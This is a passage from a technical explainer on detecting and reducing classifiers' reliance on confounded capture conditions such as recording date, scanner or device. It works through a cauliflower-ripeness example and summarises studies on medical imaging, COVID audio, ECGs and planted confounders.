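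Someone also has to decide which differences between dates are legitimate, and people may disagree. Huang and Hooker compared insurance quotes after allowing for each area's average claims costs and whether the area was in Chicago. Quotes were still 34 to 158 dollars a year higher in mostly non-white areas. The insurance industry had objected to an earlier analysis of these quotes, arguing that average claims costs are an imperfect substitute for each insurer's own estimate of risk. A cauliflower grower could similarly object that leaf colour indicates ripeness. Huang and Hooker want auditors to name and justify the legitimate factors before the test.

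### Reliance can move to a proxy

A test for differences between dates can miss a model's reliance on other capture conditions, such as brightness. Suppose engineers correct each flight's pictures so that all flights have the same average brightness. A model that favours bright pictures might then give similar average scores on every date, but it would still give higher scores to plants that were in the sun during a flight.

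An adjustment that reduces one form of reliance can make another worse. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied this with composite pictures of cars on urban or rural backgrounds, next to objects such as fire hydrants or cows. The background and the object each matched the type of car in 95 percent of training pictures. The researchers measured how much accuracy fell when only the background was unusual, when only the object was, and when both were. Methods for reducing reliance on one clue often increased reliance on the other.

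*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains this mathematically for a simple linear model. Each clue has a fixed weight, and the model is right when the combined weight of the proper evidence and any helpful clues exceeds the weight of the misleading clues. Say the plant itself has a weight of 2, brightness 3 and colour tint 1.5. When brightness is misleading but tint is helpful, the total is 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, and the model is right. If an adjustment removes the model's use of tint, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the model is wrong.

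Brightness now causes more errors, although its weight has not increased, because tint no longer compensates for it. When both clues are misleading, the adjustment improves the total from −2.5 to −1. In this linear model, removing a clue never lowers accuracy on the worst-off group of pictures, but it can lower accuracy on other groups.

Alavi got similar results with a deep network trained to recognise types of bird in pictures where both the background and a watermark were linked to the type. Training with randomly exchanged backgrounds raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5 to 93.4 percent, but lowered accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3 to 93.5 percent. Training that removed both links raised the worst group's accuracy to 98.2 percent.

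*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that the replacement clue may be one nobody has identified. It also notes that researchers usually evaluate an adjustment by its accuracy on data without the original clue, and only sometimes compare reliance before and after the adjustment.

A joint test covers several proxies at once. With Z₁ to Z_k standing for date, brightness, tint and so on, its null hypothesis is

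f(X) ⊥ (Z₁, …, Z_k) | Y

To test this, a researcher can train a regression on half the pictures of each label to predict the model's score from all the proxies, then measure how well it predicts the scores of the other half. Repeating this after shuffling the proxies within each label gives a p-value, as for a single feature. Each picture's proxies must stay together in the shuffles, so that high brightness still tends to go with late dates.

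A joint test can detect reliance spread thinly over many proxies, or reliance on a combination of them. It doesn't identify which proxy is responsible, and adding many irrelevant proxies makes a real dependence harder to find. It also can't detect reliance on an unmeasured variable unless that variable is related to one of the proxies in the test.

Continuous scores again reveal reliance better than yes-or-no decisions. In another of Alavi's experiments, a network could use eight artificial clues that all gave the same answer. Changing one clue rarely changed the decision because the other seven still indicated the original answer. A test based on changed decisions therefore found nothing in three of five runs, while a test based on changes in the score found all eight clues.

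Testing each proxy separately raises the risk of false alarms. At the 5 percent level, eight independent tests of irrelevant features give at least one false alarm about a third of the time. Holm's correction, which Alavi uses, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next smallest with 0.05/7, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

Corrections for multiple testing protect against false claims that a model uses a feature, but they make a favorable result easier to get when the aim is to show that it doesn't. A p-value of 0.015 for the recording date is significant on its own at the 5 percent level, but not under Holm's correction if it is the smallest of eight p-values. A researcher could therefore make the significant result disappear by also testing seven irrelevant features.

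Equivalence tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if the adjusted model has to pass a separate test for every feature, because the chance of wrongly passing all of them is no higher than for a single test.

### Controls for the test

Researchers can check a relevance test with a negative control, which is a feature the model can't be using. If the test often finds that feature relevant, it is unreliable. A random number is the simplest control, but it may be too easy a check. Whole blocks of pictures share a recording date and may have much else in common, so an arbitrary division of one flight into blocks is a better control for recording date.

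Alavi shows why the choice of comparison matters. One procedure in the study edits a picture to change a suspected clue and checks whether the model's score moves more than it does after trivial pixel changes. As a negative control, Alavi replaced backgrounds with others of the same type, which should have made no difference. The procedure still flagged 10 of 30 such edits as relevant, apparently because any large edit moved the scores. The number fell to zero when Alavi compared against similar harmless edits instead, but Alavi made this change after seeing the first results.

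A positive control is a feature the model is known to use. Head diameter partly fills this role in the cauliflower study. The tests still found a dependence on it after the adjustment, so they could detect some dependence in the adjusted model with 194 pictures. But the model may respond much more strongly to head diameter than to the date, so the tests could have missed a remaining dependence on the date.

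A more exact positive control adds a dependence of known size to the adjusted model's outputs. In the example where 80 percent of the errors disappeared, the error rates are 4 percent early and 10 percent late. A researcher could turn randomly chosen correct decisions on late unripe plants into errors until the late rate reached 14 percent, making the difference 10 points, which is the farmer's limit. With new samples of 50 pictures per date, an ordinary test would detect this difference only about 40 percent of the time, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the adjusted model is within the limit.

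The adjustment needs a control too. Makin and Orban de Xivry note that a change after an intervention may have other causes, and that a control group should ideally receive an otherwise identical sham treatment. If the adjustment is fine-tuning on data in which ripeness and light are unrelated, the sham would be fine-tuning for just as long on the same number of pictures, with ripeness and light still related as they were in the original data. Researchers could then compare how much each kind of fine-tuning reduces the dependence on date, using several training runs of each because results vary from run to run.

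## Test sets in which date and label are unrelated

A relevance test can detect that a model's predictions depend on the date, but it doesn't measure how many more mistakes the model would make in a year when plants ripened in dull weather. Testing the model on a balanced test set comes closer to measuring this. Researchers choose, match or weight the pictures in such a set so that capture conditions, such as the date, are unrelated to the label. A model that relies on the date should do worse on this set than on an ordinary one, and a successful adjustment should narrow the difference.

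Suppose an ordinary test set has 100 early and 100 late pictures:

| | Not ready | Ready |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 20 |
| Late | 20 | 80 |

A model that uses only the date, and calls every late plant ready, is right on 160 of the 200 pictures, or 80 percent.

### Subsampling and weighting

The simplest way to make date and label unrelated is to keep the same number of pictures from each combination of the two. The smallest combinations have 20 pictures each, so 80 of the 200 remain. The date-only model is right on 40 of them, which is no better than guessing. Each random draw discards different pictures, so researchers should repeat the draw many times and average the results.

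Weighting keeps every picture but makes some count more than others. The weight of a picture with label y and date d is

w = P(y) · P(d) / P(y, d)

Each cell's weight is the share of pictures it would have if date and label were unrelated, divided by the share it actually has. Half the pictures are early and half show ready plants, so the first share is 0.25 for every cell. The two common cells each make up 0.4 of the pictures, so their weight is 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. The two rare cells each make up 0.1, so their weight is 0.25/0.1 = 2.5.

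With the weights, the date-only model's 160 correct answers count as 160 × 0.625 = 100 and its 40 mistakes count as 40 × 2.5 = 100, so its accuracy falls from 80 to 50 percent. A model that is 75 percent accurate in every cell scores 75 percent with or without the weights.

The weighted result is less certain, because 40 pictures now supply half of it. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

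n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 200² / (160 × 0.625² + 40 × 2.5²) = 128

If the model is about equally accurate in every cell, the weighted accuracy is as uncertain as ordinary accuracy on 128 pictures, which is still better than a single subsample of 80. But the loss grows quickly as the link between date and label gets stronger. With 95 and 5 pictures in each row instead of 80 and 20, the 200 pictures would be equivalent to 38. With 99 and 1, they would be equivalent to about eight.

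Balancing several conditions at once is harder because the number of cells multiplies and many become empty. Researchers then often estimate the weights with a statistical model, which can be wrong. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a study of Parkinson's disease. Volunteers walked with a smartphone that recorded their movement, and those with the disease were usually older than those without it.

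To measure how much a classifier learned from age and sex, Chaibub Neto and colleagues shuffled the diagnoses among people of the same sex and age group, then retrained and retested the classifier. The shuffled diagnoses were still related to age and sex but had no other connection to how a person walked. The classifiers still reached an AUC of about 0.7. Weighting the training and test data using a logistic regression brought the AUC closer to 0.5 but left clear confounding (p < 10⁻¹⁶). The researchers think the relationship between age, sex and diagnosis did not follow the curve that logistic regression assumes.

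Researchers should therefore check the balance before they trust the test set, for example by training a classifier on the capture conditions alone and seeing whether it can predict the label. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* applies this check to sex and recruitment site after resampling a collection of brain scans. For the cauliflowers, a classifier given only the date should score 50 percent.

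### Matching one to one

Matching is often more practical when there are many conditions or when some vary continuously. For each ready plant, the researcher finds an unready plant from the same date in a picture of similar brightness, using each plant only once. This method needs no formula for the weights, but it does need enough suitable partners. The researcher excludes plants without a partner, so the result applies only to the kinds of plants that remain.

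In the Parkinson's data, matching worked where weighting had failed. After matching, the classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses had an average AUC of about 0.5, so they were no longer learning from age and sex. Their scores varied much more from shuffle to shuffle, because the matched test set was smaller.

### Holding out whole dates

The methods so far can use pictures from dates that also appear in the training data. A held-out date is absent from both training and tuning, so the model can't have memorised that day's particular haze or sensor fault. Testing on held-out dates is therefore the closest of the four methods to using the model next season.

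Condition and label can still be related in a test set from a held-out date. If the held-out flight took place on a bright day and 80 percent of its plants are ready, a model that labels every plant in a bright picture as ready will be right 80 percent of the time, even though the date was not in its training data. With equal numbers of ready and unready plants from that flight, the same model would score 50 percent.

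Light that is constant during a flight can't help a model rank ready plants above unready ones, but it can raise all their scores. The AUC for that flight could then be high even if the model calls too many plants ready. Researchers should also report accuracy separately for ready and unready plants.

Testing on held-out dates requires many dates. If accuracy on four held-out dates is 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, the average is 75 percent, but a 95 percent interval for the average over similar dates runs from about 54 to 96 percent. Taking more pictures on the same four days would hardly narrow that interval.

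Information from the held-out date can also easily leak into the adjustment. For example, feature regression may subtract the new batch's average.

### Dates with only one label

None of these methods can show whether a model relies on a date if that date contains only one label. Making the date's cells equal in size would leave them empty, a ready plant would have no unready plant to match it with, and the formula for the weights would divide by zero. Holding out the date would still produce a score, but a model that called every plant ready would get 100 percent on a date with only ready plants.

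If every early plant is unready and every late plant is ready, a model that judges the plants perfectly and a model that judges only the date give identical answers on every picture. No statistical method can distinguish the two models without pictures of ready early plants or unready late ones. In the cauliflower study, the test set seems to include only ready plants from the last flight, so a balanced test could use at most the other three flights.

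### What to report for the base and adjusted models

The most useful figures are the accuracy in each cell, because readers can use them to calculate the accuracy for any other link between date and label. In this invented comparison, both models classify the 200 pictures from the start of the section:

| | Base model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Early, not ready | 72 of 80 (90%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
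| Early, ready | 10 of 20 (50%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Late, not ready | 10 of 20 (50%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Late, ready | 72 of 80 (90%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Ordinary accuracy | 82% | 83% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 80% |
| Drop, with 95% interval | 12 points (7 to 17) | 3 points (−1 to 7) |

The adjustment greatly improves accuracy in the two rare cells but barely changes ordinary accuracy. If the link between date and label were reversed, making the rare cells common, the base model would be right 58 percent of the time and the adjusted model 77 percent.

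The size of the drop depends on both the model and the test set. Here it is 0.3 times the difference in accuracy between the common and rare cells. If the ordinary test set had 95 and 5 pictures in each row, the factor would be 0.45 and the drop for the same base model would be 18 points. Drops on different datasets are therefore not directly comparable. Both models should be evaluated on the same test sets, and a paired bootstrap can give an interval for the nine-point improvement.

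Accuracy in the worst cell shows how badly the model can fail, but is also the least certain figure. The base model is right on 10 of 20 early ready plants, which gives an interval of about 30 to 70 percent. Picking the lowest of several results also makes a model look worse than it is. A model with a true accuracy of 75 percent in all four cells would score about 67 percent, on average, in its lowest-scoring cell.

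Accuracy can also drop without any reliance on the date, because the rare cells may contain harder cases. A plant that is ready on an early date has probably only just become ready, and one that is not ready on a late date may be nearly there. Suppose a model that uses only the plant's appearance is right on 95 percent of clear cases and 65 percent of borderline ones. If a fifth of the plants in the common cells and four fifths of those in the rare cells are borderline, its accuracy is 89 percent in the common cells and 71 percent in the rare ones. Its overall accuracy then drops from about 85 percent on the ordinary test set to 80 percent on the balanced one.

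### Hip X-rays matched on hospital variables

Hospitals treat patients differently when they suspect a fracture, and this can leave traces in an X-ray. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a fracture classifier on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system. They tested it on 5,970 more, of which 207 showed fractures. They also built four smaller test sets, each with all 207 fracture images and about as many without a fracture. For the matched sets, they paired each fracture image with the most similar image without a fracture.

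| How they chose images without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.78 |
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in hospital variables | 0.52 |

The hospital variables included the scanner, the department, the study date and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. When these were matched too, the classifier did no better than guessing (interval 0.46 to 0.58). The random selection is a useful control because it shows that the smaller number of images did not cause the fall in performance.

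Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed a problem with the classifier. Matching next on symptoms also happened to equalise the fracture rates of the two most-used scanners. The fall to 0.67 may therefore come partly from the scanner, and the study can't separate the scanner's effect from that of the study date or any other single variable.

The final drop may also overstate the classifier's reliance on these variables. Doctors mark orders as urgent partly because a patient seems to have a fracture, so the matched patients without one may have been unusually hard to tell apart from those with one. But a classifier that detected fractures well should still have done better than chance.

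Badgeley and colleagues also tested an Australian fracture model, which scored 0.99 on both a random selection and the matched set, so matching does not lower every model's score. That model cropped the X-ray to the hip joint and then examined it in high resolution, whereas the New York classifier used the whole image at low resolution and reduced it to ten numbers. However, the Australian data included fewer variables for matching, so the test was less strict.

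### Coughs and sentences recorded during the pandemic

In a much larger study, *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) tested whether voice recordings could reveal COVID-19. By July 2022, they had found 93 published papers that reported evidence for this, 44 of them with performance above 0.90. They collected recordings from 67,842 people in England, 23,514 of whom had tested positive. Their best network used recordings of people reading a sentence aloud and reached an AUC of 0.846 on a random test set.

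Most participants in one of the two recruitment channels had taken a test because they had symptoms. Symptoms therefore correlated with infection at 0.66 among participants, compared with an estimated 0.15 in the general population. The researchers built a matched test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, with equal numbers of each in every combination of recruitment channel, ten-year age band, gender and six yes-or-no health items such as cough and sore throat. On this set, the AUC fell to 0.619.

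They also matched people who joined after 29 November 2021, whose data they had kept out of training. The AUC for this group was 0.621, so the result for matched people also held in the later period. Matching the training data too barely helped, with AUCs of 0.635 on the first matched set and 0.604 on the later one.

Symptoms are not capture conditions, and COVID-19 does cause coughs. Coppock and colleagues matched on symptoms to find out what the recording added beyond what people can report without AI. The fall to 0.62 means that most of the lost performance came from information a questionnaire could provide, not that the lost performance was false.

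To estimate accuracy in actual use, the researchers built another test set with roughly the same mix of ages and symptoms as the general population. In one version, where 20 percent of uninfected people had symptoms, a classifier using the recordings scored 0.733, while one using symptoms and demographic data scored 0.757. A balanced test set can't replace this kind of test, because symptoms and infection are related in the population that would use the tool.

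Even the remaining 0.62 may not come entirely from the disease. In one experiment, the researchers replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. A simpler classifier's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55, still above the 0.50 expected by chance. They interpret this as a sign of unmatched conditions, such as the place of recording, but do not consider the evidence conclusive.

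### Equal numbers of each label are not enough

Test sets often contain as many positive as negative examples, and researchers may also call these sets balanced. The source of an example can still predict its label in such a set. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* demonstrates this using 5,814 mouse skull scans from 23 studies. The task was to distinguish mutants from controls, and the test set had 211 of each.

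A network given the scans was right 87.2 percent of the time, compared with 87.4 percent for a classifier given only the study each mouse came from. Most controls came from studies that contained no mutants, so the study alone was often enough to identify a mouse as a control.

The network misclassified 7 of 158 controls from the mutant-free studies as mutants, compared with 36 of 53 controls from studies that also had mutants. Its AUC was 0.73 for the nine studies with both groups in the test set and 0.992 for the remaining mice. The 0.73 figure still includes comparisons between mutants from one study and controls from another. Within the three studies that had more than five test controls, the AUCs were 0.59, 0.77 and 0.85.

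Two classifiers based on the positions of landmarks on the skull scored in the 80s on the full test set and near chance on the nine studies, so the problem is not limited to deep networks. Because of how the studies supplied the data, any method that could recognise the source study could use it to predict the label.

The researchers then subsampled the data to build a matched collection. Within each combination of study, strain and life phase, they kept equal numbers of mutants and controls of each sex, and dropped combinations with fewer than five mice per group. This left only 924 mice from seven studies. A classifier given only these recorded details now performed at chance.

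On this collection, networks trained from scratch reached an average AUC of 0.77 to 0.79 within the matched groups. The best landmark classifier reached 0.72, though the difference may be due to chance. The scans therefore contained information beyond the study and strain. Because the networks were new, these results do not show that the original network used that information.

Performance fell again when the researchers held out one study at a time, with the networks averaging an AUC of 0.63 to 0.65. In one study, of a gene called *Shh*, the mutants had larger skulls than the controls, while mutants in the other studies had smaller or similar skulls. When that study was held out, every classifier's AUC fell to chance or below. This failure may have nothing to do with scanners, since different mutations can affect the skull differently. Likewise, a drop in performance on a held-out date can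 come from a real change in the plants.

This test could not be used for a second task, identifying the mutated gene, because each of the 16 gene labels came from a single study. Holding out a label's study removed that label from the training data.

### Fine-tuning that increased reliance on age

An adjustment can make a model rely more on a confounded feature without this showing in its ordinary accuracy. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, found this in a network that detects glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The confounded feature was the patient's age. Glaucoma is more common in older people, just as ripe plants are more common at later recording dates, but a healthy eye should not get a high score because the patient is old.

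In the PAPILA dataset of 420 eyes, the healthy people were younger than the patients. A second dataset, ODIR-5K, had 6,713 eyes and only a weak link between age and glaucoma. Sharma compared a simple classifier on the features of RETFound, an existing network, with versions of RETFound in which the last four of its 24 blocks were fine-tuned. Sharma ran each fine-tuning experiment three times with different random seeds.

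| | PAPILA, before | PAPILA, after | ODIR-5K, before | ODIR-5K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all eyes | 0.826 | 0.827–0.837 | 0.827 | 0.910–0.912 |
| Drop on age-matched eyes | 0.042 | 0.097–0.111 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Correlation of score with age, eyes without glaucoma | 0.26 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

To measure the drop, Sharma matched each glaucomatous eye to a healthy eye from someone within two years of the same age, and averaged the results over 20 sets of pairs. On PAPILA, fine-tuning left the ordinary AUC almost unchanged, but the AUC on matched eyes fell from about 0.78 to between 0.72 and 0.74. The model's scores for healthy eyes also became much more closely related to age. On ODIR-5K, fine-tuning raised the AUC on matched eyes nearly as much as it raised the ordinary AUC.

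The increase in the PAPILA drop was statistically significant in all three runs, but only just, with an interval of 0.006 to 0.118 in the first run. The runs used the same small dataset, which allowed at most 79 pairs, so they are not independent confirmations. Sharma points out that the two datasets differ in size as well as in their link with age, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. This fine-tuning was meant to improve the classifier, not to reduce its reliance on age, but an adjustment by fine-tuning carries the same risk if its training data still contain the confounding.

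A related experiment in the same study shows why it matters which features are matched. Disease classifiers became less accurate in all 12 combinations of network and disease dataset when the information about age and sex that a linear classifier could read was removed from the network's features. The classifiers may have been using age and sex as clues. The disease may also change an image in some of the same ways as ageing, in which case the removal would also have destroyed signs of disease.

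If age and sex were only clues, removing them should cause no loss once patients and healthy people are matched. After matching on age alone, a small but consistent loss remained in four of the 12 combinations. After matching on sex too, none showed a loss statistically distinguishable from zero. Matching on age alone would have led Sharma to mistake reliance on sex for real signs of disease. Averaging over 20 matchings also helped, because a single matching had shown only two of the four losses.

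The test can't reliably detect losses below about 0.005 AUC, and PAPILA had too few pairs to match on sex. Sharma also did not match on site or camera, so either could have affected the results.

### Reversing the link between device and diagnosis

A model's score may drop on a balanced test set because the cases are harder, because the model relies on capture conditions, or both. To separate these causes, *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) compared each model with a second one trained on data without the confounding. Its main data were 8,888 ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from two devices at one site. On one device 82 percent of the ECGs were normal, compared with 29 percent on the other.

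Two existing networks, ECGFounder and CLEF-Small, converted the ECGs into features. The researchers trained two simple heads on each network's features: an exposed head on the data as they were, and a control head on the same data weighted by P(y)P(d)/P(y,d), where d now stands for the device. The weighting made device and diagnosis unrelated in the control head's training data.

They tested both heads on the same ECGs under several sets of weights. One set kept the natural link between device and diagnosis, another removed it, and a third reversed it. In the cauliflower example, reversing the link between date and label would require weights of 0.25 for the common cells and 4 for the rare ones. The date-only model would then score 20 percent, and the effective sample size would be about 62.

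They call the result excess vulnerability:

G = (exposed, natural − exposed, reversed) − (control, natural − control, reversed)

where each term is an AUC. If reversing the link makes the remaining cases harder for everyone, both heads lose accuracy and the difference cancels out.

The adjustment removed from the features the single direction that best separated the two devices among ECGs with the same diagnosis. Neither head received further training. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the adjustment only if it reduced G by more than removing any of 100 random directions did. They also required that the control head's AUC, measured with the link removed, fall by no more than 0.01, even at the unfavourable end of the confidence interval.

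| Network and head | Natural link | No link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEF-Small, exposed | 0.903 | 0.845 | 0.790 |
| CLEF-Small, exposed, adjusted | 0.805 | 0.828 | 0.847 |
| CLEF-Small, control | 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.831 |
| CLEF-Small, control, adjusted | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.847 |
| ECGFounder, exposed | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.878 |
| ECGFounder, exposed, adjusted | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.913 |
| ECGFounder, control | 0.936 | 0.914 | 0.895 |
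| ECGFounder, control, adjusted | 0.910 | 0.911 | 0.913 |

For CLEF-Small, G fell by 63 percent, from 0.060 to 0.022, a larger reduction than with any random direction. But the control head lost 0.039 with the link removed, well over the margin, so the researchers rejected the adjustment. They concluded that the direction carried information about the diagnosis as well as the device.

The 63 percent reduction also makes the adjustment look better than it was. The adjusted exposed head did worse with the natural link than with the reversed one, so its dependence on the device had changed direction. G was still positive only because the control head had reversed even more strongly. These reversals can't be seen from the percentage alone, which is a good reason to publish the separate AUCs.

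For ECGFounder, G fell from 0.023 to 0.002, a reduction of 91 percent, and the control head lost only 0.004. The researchers accepted this adjustment, although it lowered the exposed head's AUC with the natural link from 0.943 to 0.911. The adjustment protects against a change in devices or patients, but a hospital where neither changed would get slightly worse predictions.

The ECGFounder result also suggests that G can understate reliance. Before the adjustment, reversing the link lowered the control head's AUC by about 0.04. After the adjustment, the control head did about equally well under all three sets of weights. The control head had therefore probably been using some of the same device-related information as the exposed head, so subtracting its drop in AUC removed that shared reliance from G.

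As a negative control, Mussabayeva and colleagues applied the test at another site, to two devices whose use had almost no natural link with the diagnosis. G was 0.00007, so the weighting itself did not create the effect. The test also detected reliance in brain recordings where the researchers had deliberately linked the choice of reference electrode to the diagnosis during training. Device information was somewhat easier to read from ECGFounder's features than from CLEF-Small's, but CLEF-Small's exposed head relied on it more.

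The weighting used reasonable numbers of ECGs. The researchers had divided the data into five parts, called folds, and the smallest cell in any test fold had 83 ECGs. The largest weight was 5.31, and the effective sample size was at least 756 ECGs in every fold of about 1,780. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling whole patients, because some patients had several ECGs.

### What else changes with the date or device

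The ECG study doesn't establish that the devices themselves caused the effect, because the two devices were also used on different patients in different years. A head given only each patient's age and sex and the year of recording had a G of 0.061, about the same as CLEF-Small's exposed head. Among ECGs from 1990 to 1999, G was 0.050 for CLEF-Small and 0.014 for ECGFounder. Among ECGs that a person had checked, G was only 0.006 and 0.002 respectively, but the smallest cell there had seven ECGs. The accepted adjustment may therefore have removed more traces of the patients or the period than of the hardware.

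Matching also cannot balance a condition that nobody recorded. Three scanners produced the mouse skull images, but the collection doesn't list which scanner produced each one. If a study scanned its mutants on one machine and its controls on another, a network could use the difference between scanners to tell them apart, even in the matched collection. The landmark classifiers would be less affected, because they use positions rather than image brightness.

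In the cauliflower field, a balanced test would still not separate the effect of light from that of plant age, since neither varied much within a flight. A farm could separate the two by planting parts of a field a week or two apart, so that each flight included plants of several ages in the same light.

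## Experiments that build the confounding in on purpose

We don't know how strongly the cauliflower model relied on the light before its adjustment, so we can't tell how much of that reliance the adjustment removed. Researchers can avoid this problem with a planted confounder, a link between a condition and the label that they build into the training data. They then know the condition and the strength of the link, and they can produce test pictures in which the link is absent or reversed. This lets them score both an adjustment and the tests people use to judge adjustments.

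### The design

Suppose engineers add a slight yellow tint to some cauliflower pictures. In the training data, 98 percent of the ready plants have the tint and 98 percent of the unready ones don't. The engineers train a base model on these pictures and adjust it. They also train a reference model on pictures in which the tint has nothing to do with ripeness. In this invented example, they test all three models with the link as it was in training, with no link, and with the link reversed:

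| Link in the test pictures | Base model | Adjusted model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 96% | 90% | 92% |
| Absent | 54% | 80% | 92% |
| Reversed | 12% | 70% | 92% |

When the link is absent, the base model is 38 points worse than the reference model. The adjustment recovers 26 of those points, or about two thirds. Field data rarely allow this calculation, because they seldom contain enough unconfounded pictures to train a reference model.

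The engineers would repeat the experiment with weaker links and with no link at all. If an adjustment raises accuracy even when the training data contained no link, it must do something besides reduce reliance on the tint. The engineers can also use these models to check how well a relevance test works. The test should rarely detect a dependence in the reference model, and the weakest link at which it usually detects one indicates how much reliance it can miss. Spisak did this in simulations with artificial predictions, and planting a confounder makes it possible with real networks.

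### Some planted links have little effect

A strong link in the training data does not guarantee strong reliance. Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, planted several links in MRI scans from more than 900 breast cancer patients. Their networks had to tell slices of a scan that showed a tumour from slices that didn't. For each planted link, they took all the tumour slices from patients with one property and all the tumour-free slices from patients with another, so the link was total in both the training and the validation data. The test slices came from randomly chosen patients. These are the accuracies of one of their two types of network:

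| Planted condition | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (three training sets) | 0.71–0.76 | 0.77–0.82 |
| Strength of the scanner's magnetic field | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Vertical orientation | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Ethnicity | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Menopause | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Type of surgery planned | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The scanners' field strength was either 1.5 or 3 tesla, which affects noise and sharpness across the whole image. Won and colleagues write that people can't distinguish the two field strengths by eye, yet the networks learned to do so almost perfectly and ignored the tumours. Ten repetitions with different patients gave the same result. Orientation had an equally strong effect. Won and colleagues call it a local feature because turning an image upside down changes where things are but not how the tissue looks.

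The type of surgery had little or no effect, although its link with the label was just as strong, presumably because a network can't easily detect it from a single slice. Reliance therefore depends on how easy the condition is to detect, how hard the real task is, and how strongly the condition is linked with the label.

The orientation result also shows why a test set should contain both values of the planted condition. Won and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 0.04 and a negative predictive value of 1.00, which can't both be right if half the test slices show tumours and accuracy is 0.52. The numbers fit if they are instead the shares of tumour and tumour-free slices that the network classified correctly. In that case, the network classified nearly every test slice as tumour-free, probably because nearly all faced the same way. The test then shows that the network failed,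 but not how it would classify a tumour slice in each orientation.

### Early attempts to remove a planted link

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, combined a planted link with a comparison network and an adjustment. They trained networks to diagnose heart failure in patients with acute respiratory failure, choosing the training patients so that an attribute such as age or sex matched the diagnosis exactly. They trained the comparison networks on a similar number of patients without the link, and tested both on 111 patients in whom diagnosis and attribute were unrelated. With sex as the planted condition, the AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.81 without the link. For diagnosing pneumonia in two public collections, the AUC was 0.53 with the link and 0.78 without it in one collection, and 0.63 with the link and 0.82 without it in the other.

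Jabbour and colleagues trained a network on public X-rays and then on a second task, diagnosing pneumonia in patients from their own hospital, among whom pneumonia was unrelated to the planted attribute. They then froze this backbone and trained a new head to recognise heart failure, using the confounded data. When the planted attribute was age, the AUC rose from 0.66 (interval 0.54 to 0.77) to 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92). The heart-failure score also became worse at predicting the patient's age group, so the network was relying less on age.

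In the blond-hair experiment by Deng and colleagues, by contrast, training a new head on confounded data brought the reliance back. The backbones may explain the difference. Deng and colleagues could still predict a person's sex from their backbone's output with high accuracy, whereas Jabbour and colleagues expected a backbone trained on an unconfounded task to store less about the attribute. A cauliflower grower might struggle to find an unconfounded task, because almost anything that changes as a plant grows is linked to the date.

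Bissoto, Valle and Avila were less optimistic in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020). Earlier work had shown that networks could still diagnose skin lesions much better than chance when a black box covered the lesion and at least 70 percent of the picture. To find out what the networks were using, Bissoto and colleagues labelled 3,466 pictures by hand for seven kinds of artefact: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. In the larger of their two datasets, networks trained to detect the artefacts reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.98. But each artefact was only modestly correlated with the diagnosis.

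Bissoto and colleagues suggest that networks may combine many weak clues or, more likely in their view, use equipment differences that people can't see. Either explanation would make recording date hard to deal with, because a single planted artefact would not represent it well.

To test an adjustment, Bissoto and colleagues built "trap sets" of skin lesion images, in which artefacts were strongly linked to the diagnosis in training and had the opposite link in testing. A network that relies on the artefacts should do badly on such a test. The adjustment, called gradient reversal, added a second head that learned to detect the artefacts, and changed the backbone to make that head worse at detecting them. They concluded that the methods of the time were not ready to stop networks from relying on artefacts in skin lesion images.

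When condition and label are linked, using gradient reversal to remove information about the condition also removes information about the label. If ripe plants are usually in bright pictures, any feature that reveals ripeness also carries information about brightness, so removing all information about brightness removes some about ripeness. In 2021 the Jena group behind the relevance tests proposed conditional adversarial debiasing, which penalises dependence between the features and the condition only among pictures with the same label. They tested it on pictures of cats and dogs, with fur colour as the planted condition.

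### Five adjustments compared in 2026

Since then, researchers have developed adjustments that act on particular directions in a network's features or add generated pictures to the training data. They have also begun to test adjustments with much less data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods on the same base models, using these collections:

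- Squares, computer-generated pictures in which the label is whether a small red square is dark or bright, and the planted condition is the brightness of the background
- portraits of celebrities who are smiling or not, with a watermark that is more opaque in one class
- portraits of people with and without blond hair, with the person's sex as the planted condition
- tissue samples with and without breast cancer, from two hospitals whose samples differ in colour
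- ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, where the number of cell layers defines the stage but the later stage is usually larger

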